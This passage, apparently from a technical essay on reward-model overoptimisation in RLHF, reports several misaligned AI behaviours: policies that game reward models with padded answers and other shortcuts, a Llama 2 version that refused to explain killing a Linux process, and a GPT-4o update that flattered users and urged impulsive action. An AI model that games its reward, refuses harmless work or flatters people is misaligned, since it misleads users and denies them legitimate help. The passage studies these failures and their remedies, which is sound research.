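Length is the best-known surface feature that policies exploit. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and training against it then produces padded answers. In other experiments with the same set-up, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. The same problem occurs when a policy is trained directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward model. In the 2024 study of direct methods, smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length leaves other shortcuts available, and in that study adding a length correction to the training objective didn't cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

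Safety training can go wrong in a similar way. A version of Llama 2, Meta's chatbot, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) presents this as a likely result of a reward model that overvalues cautious phrases. Meta trained the chatbot on pairwise comparisons, but the refusal alone doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

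Flattery is harder to detect, because the people giving the feedback may like it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update shifted the model towards pleasing users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

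The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

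Users give a thumbs-up to a single response without comparing it to another, so this case isn't evidence that pairwise comparisons cause flattery. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment, and it published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But the case does show that favourable tests can fail to reveal a problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The laboratory studies had a measure of true quality, which fell, whereas the measure here was users' immediate approval, which stayed high and didn't reveal the problem.

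### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but when Gao and colleagues varied its strength, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. At a given distance, it raised the reward model's score without measurably improving true quality. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer still needs some independent measure of quality to know where to stop.

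Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. In the earlier example with random errors, averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the quality of the highest-scoring of 100 responses from 1.8 to 2.3. If all five shared half of their error variance, quality would reach only 2.0. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share mistakes, such as scoring long responses too highly, and averaging does not remove shared mistakes. Lambert and Calandra, reviewing earlier experiments, describe such ensembles as a partial remedy.

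Fresh comparisons target the cause more directly, because people judge the kinds of responses that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model k times during a run of the same total length. The gain in quality increases by

β × d × ln k

At the distance where a single run would peak, the gain without retraining is β × d. Two rounds would therefore increase it by 69 per cent, and four rounds would more than double it. These predictions assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they must fail for very short rounds. They fit what Christiano and colleagues found when they collected all the comparisons at the start and their Pong player got stuck in endless volleys. Fresh comparisons can't correct random error captured by α, or a flaw that raters keep missing.

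A recent experiment suggests that using a calibrated reward can also help. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge whose stated probability that an answer is correct matches how often such answers are correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, even as the policy's answers changed. The run was short, the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the questions had known answers. Calibration is much harder to check for questions without known answers, such as which of two poems is better.

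### Do benchmarks predict how good the policy will be?

Developers choose reward models partly by their scores on benchmarks such as RewardBench. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models usually agreed with at most 60 to 75 per cent of held-out human comparisons. Because people disagree with one another, the best achievable figure is well below 100 per cent, but its exact value is unknown.

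*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, *RewardBench 2*, in which the reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. They tested how well its scores predict results in two uses of reward models.

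A reward model's benchmark score predicts the results of best-of-n sampling well. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of picking the best of 16 responses. For reinforcement learning, the score is mostly useful for identifying bad reward models. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those with scores from about 50 to 68 led to similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when they were trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy.

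This difference makes sense because best-of-n sampling chooses among responses the original policy already writes, while reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, so a fixed test set becomes less and less relevant. Shang and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts themselves. Ignoring mistakes that are harmless according to their theory usually made accuracy a better predictor, but still not a reliable one.

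Benchmarks may miss, among other things, why a reward model prefers one response to another. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than 1 percentage point, using each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

The two reward models differed much more in their written reasoning. On one benchmark, the model that led to the collapse gave an unsound reason for 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for the other. In one example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judgement may learn to write bullet points.

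Two reward models are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse, so Lai and colleagues also trained judges that were rewarded only when both the choice and the reason were right. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way gave unsound reasons for 29 per cent of its correct choices on the same benchmark, compared with 47 per cent when training rewarded the choice alone. Policies trained with the new judges improved consistently on science, coding, instruction following and general tasks. Whether a reason counted as sound depended on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them.
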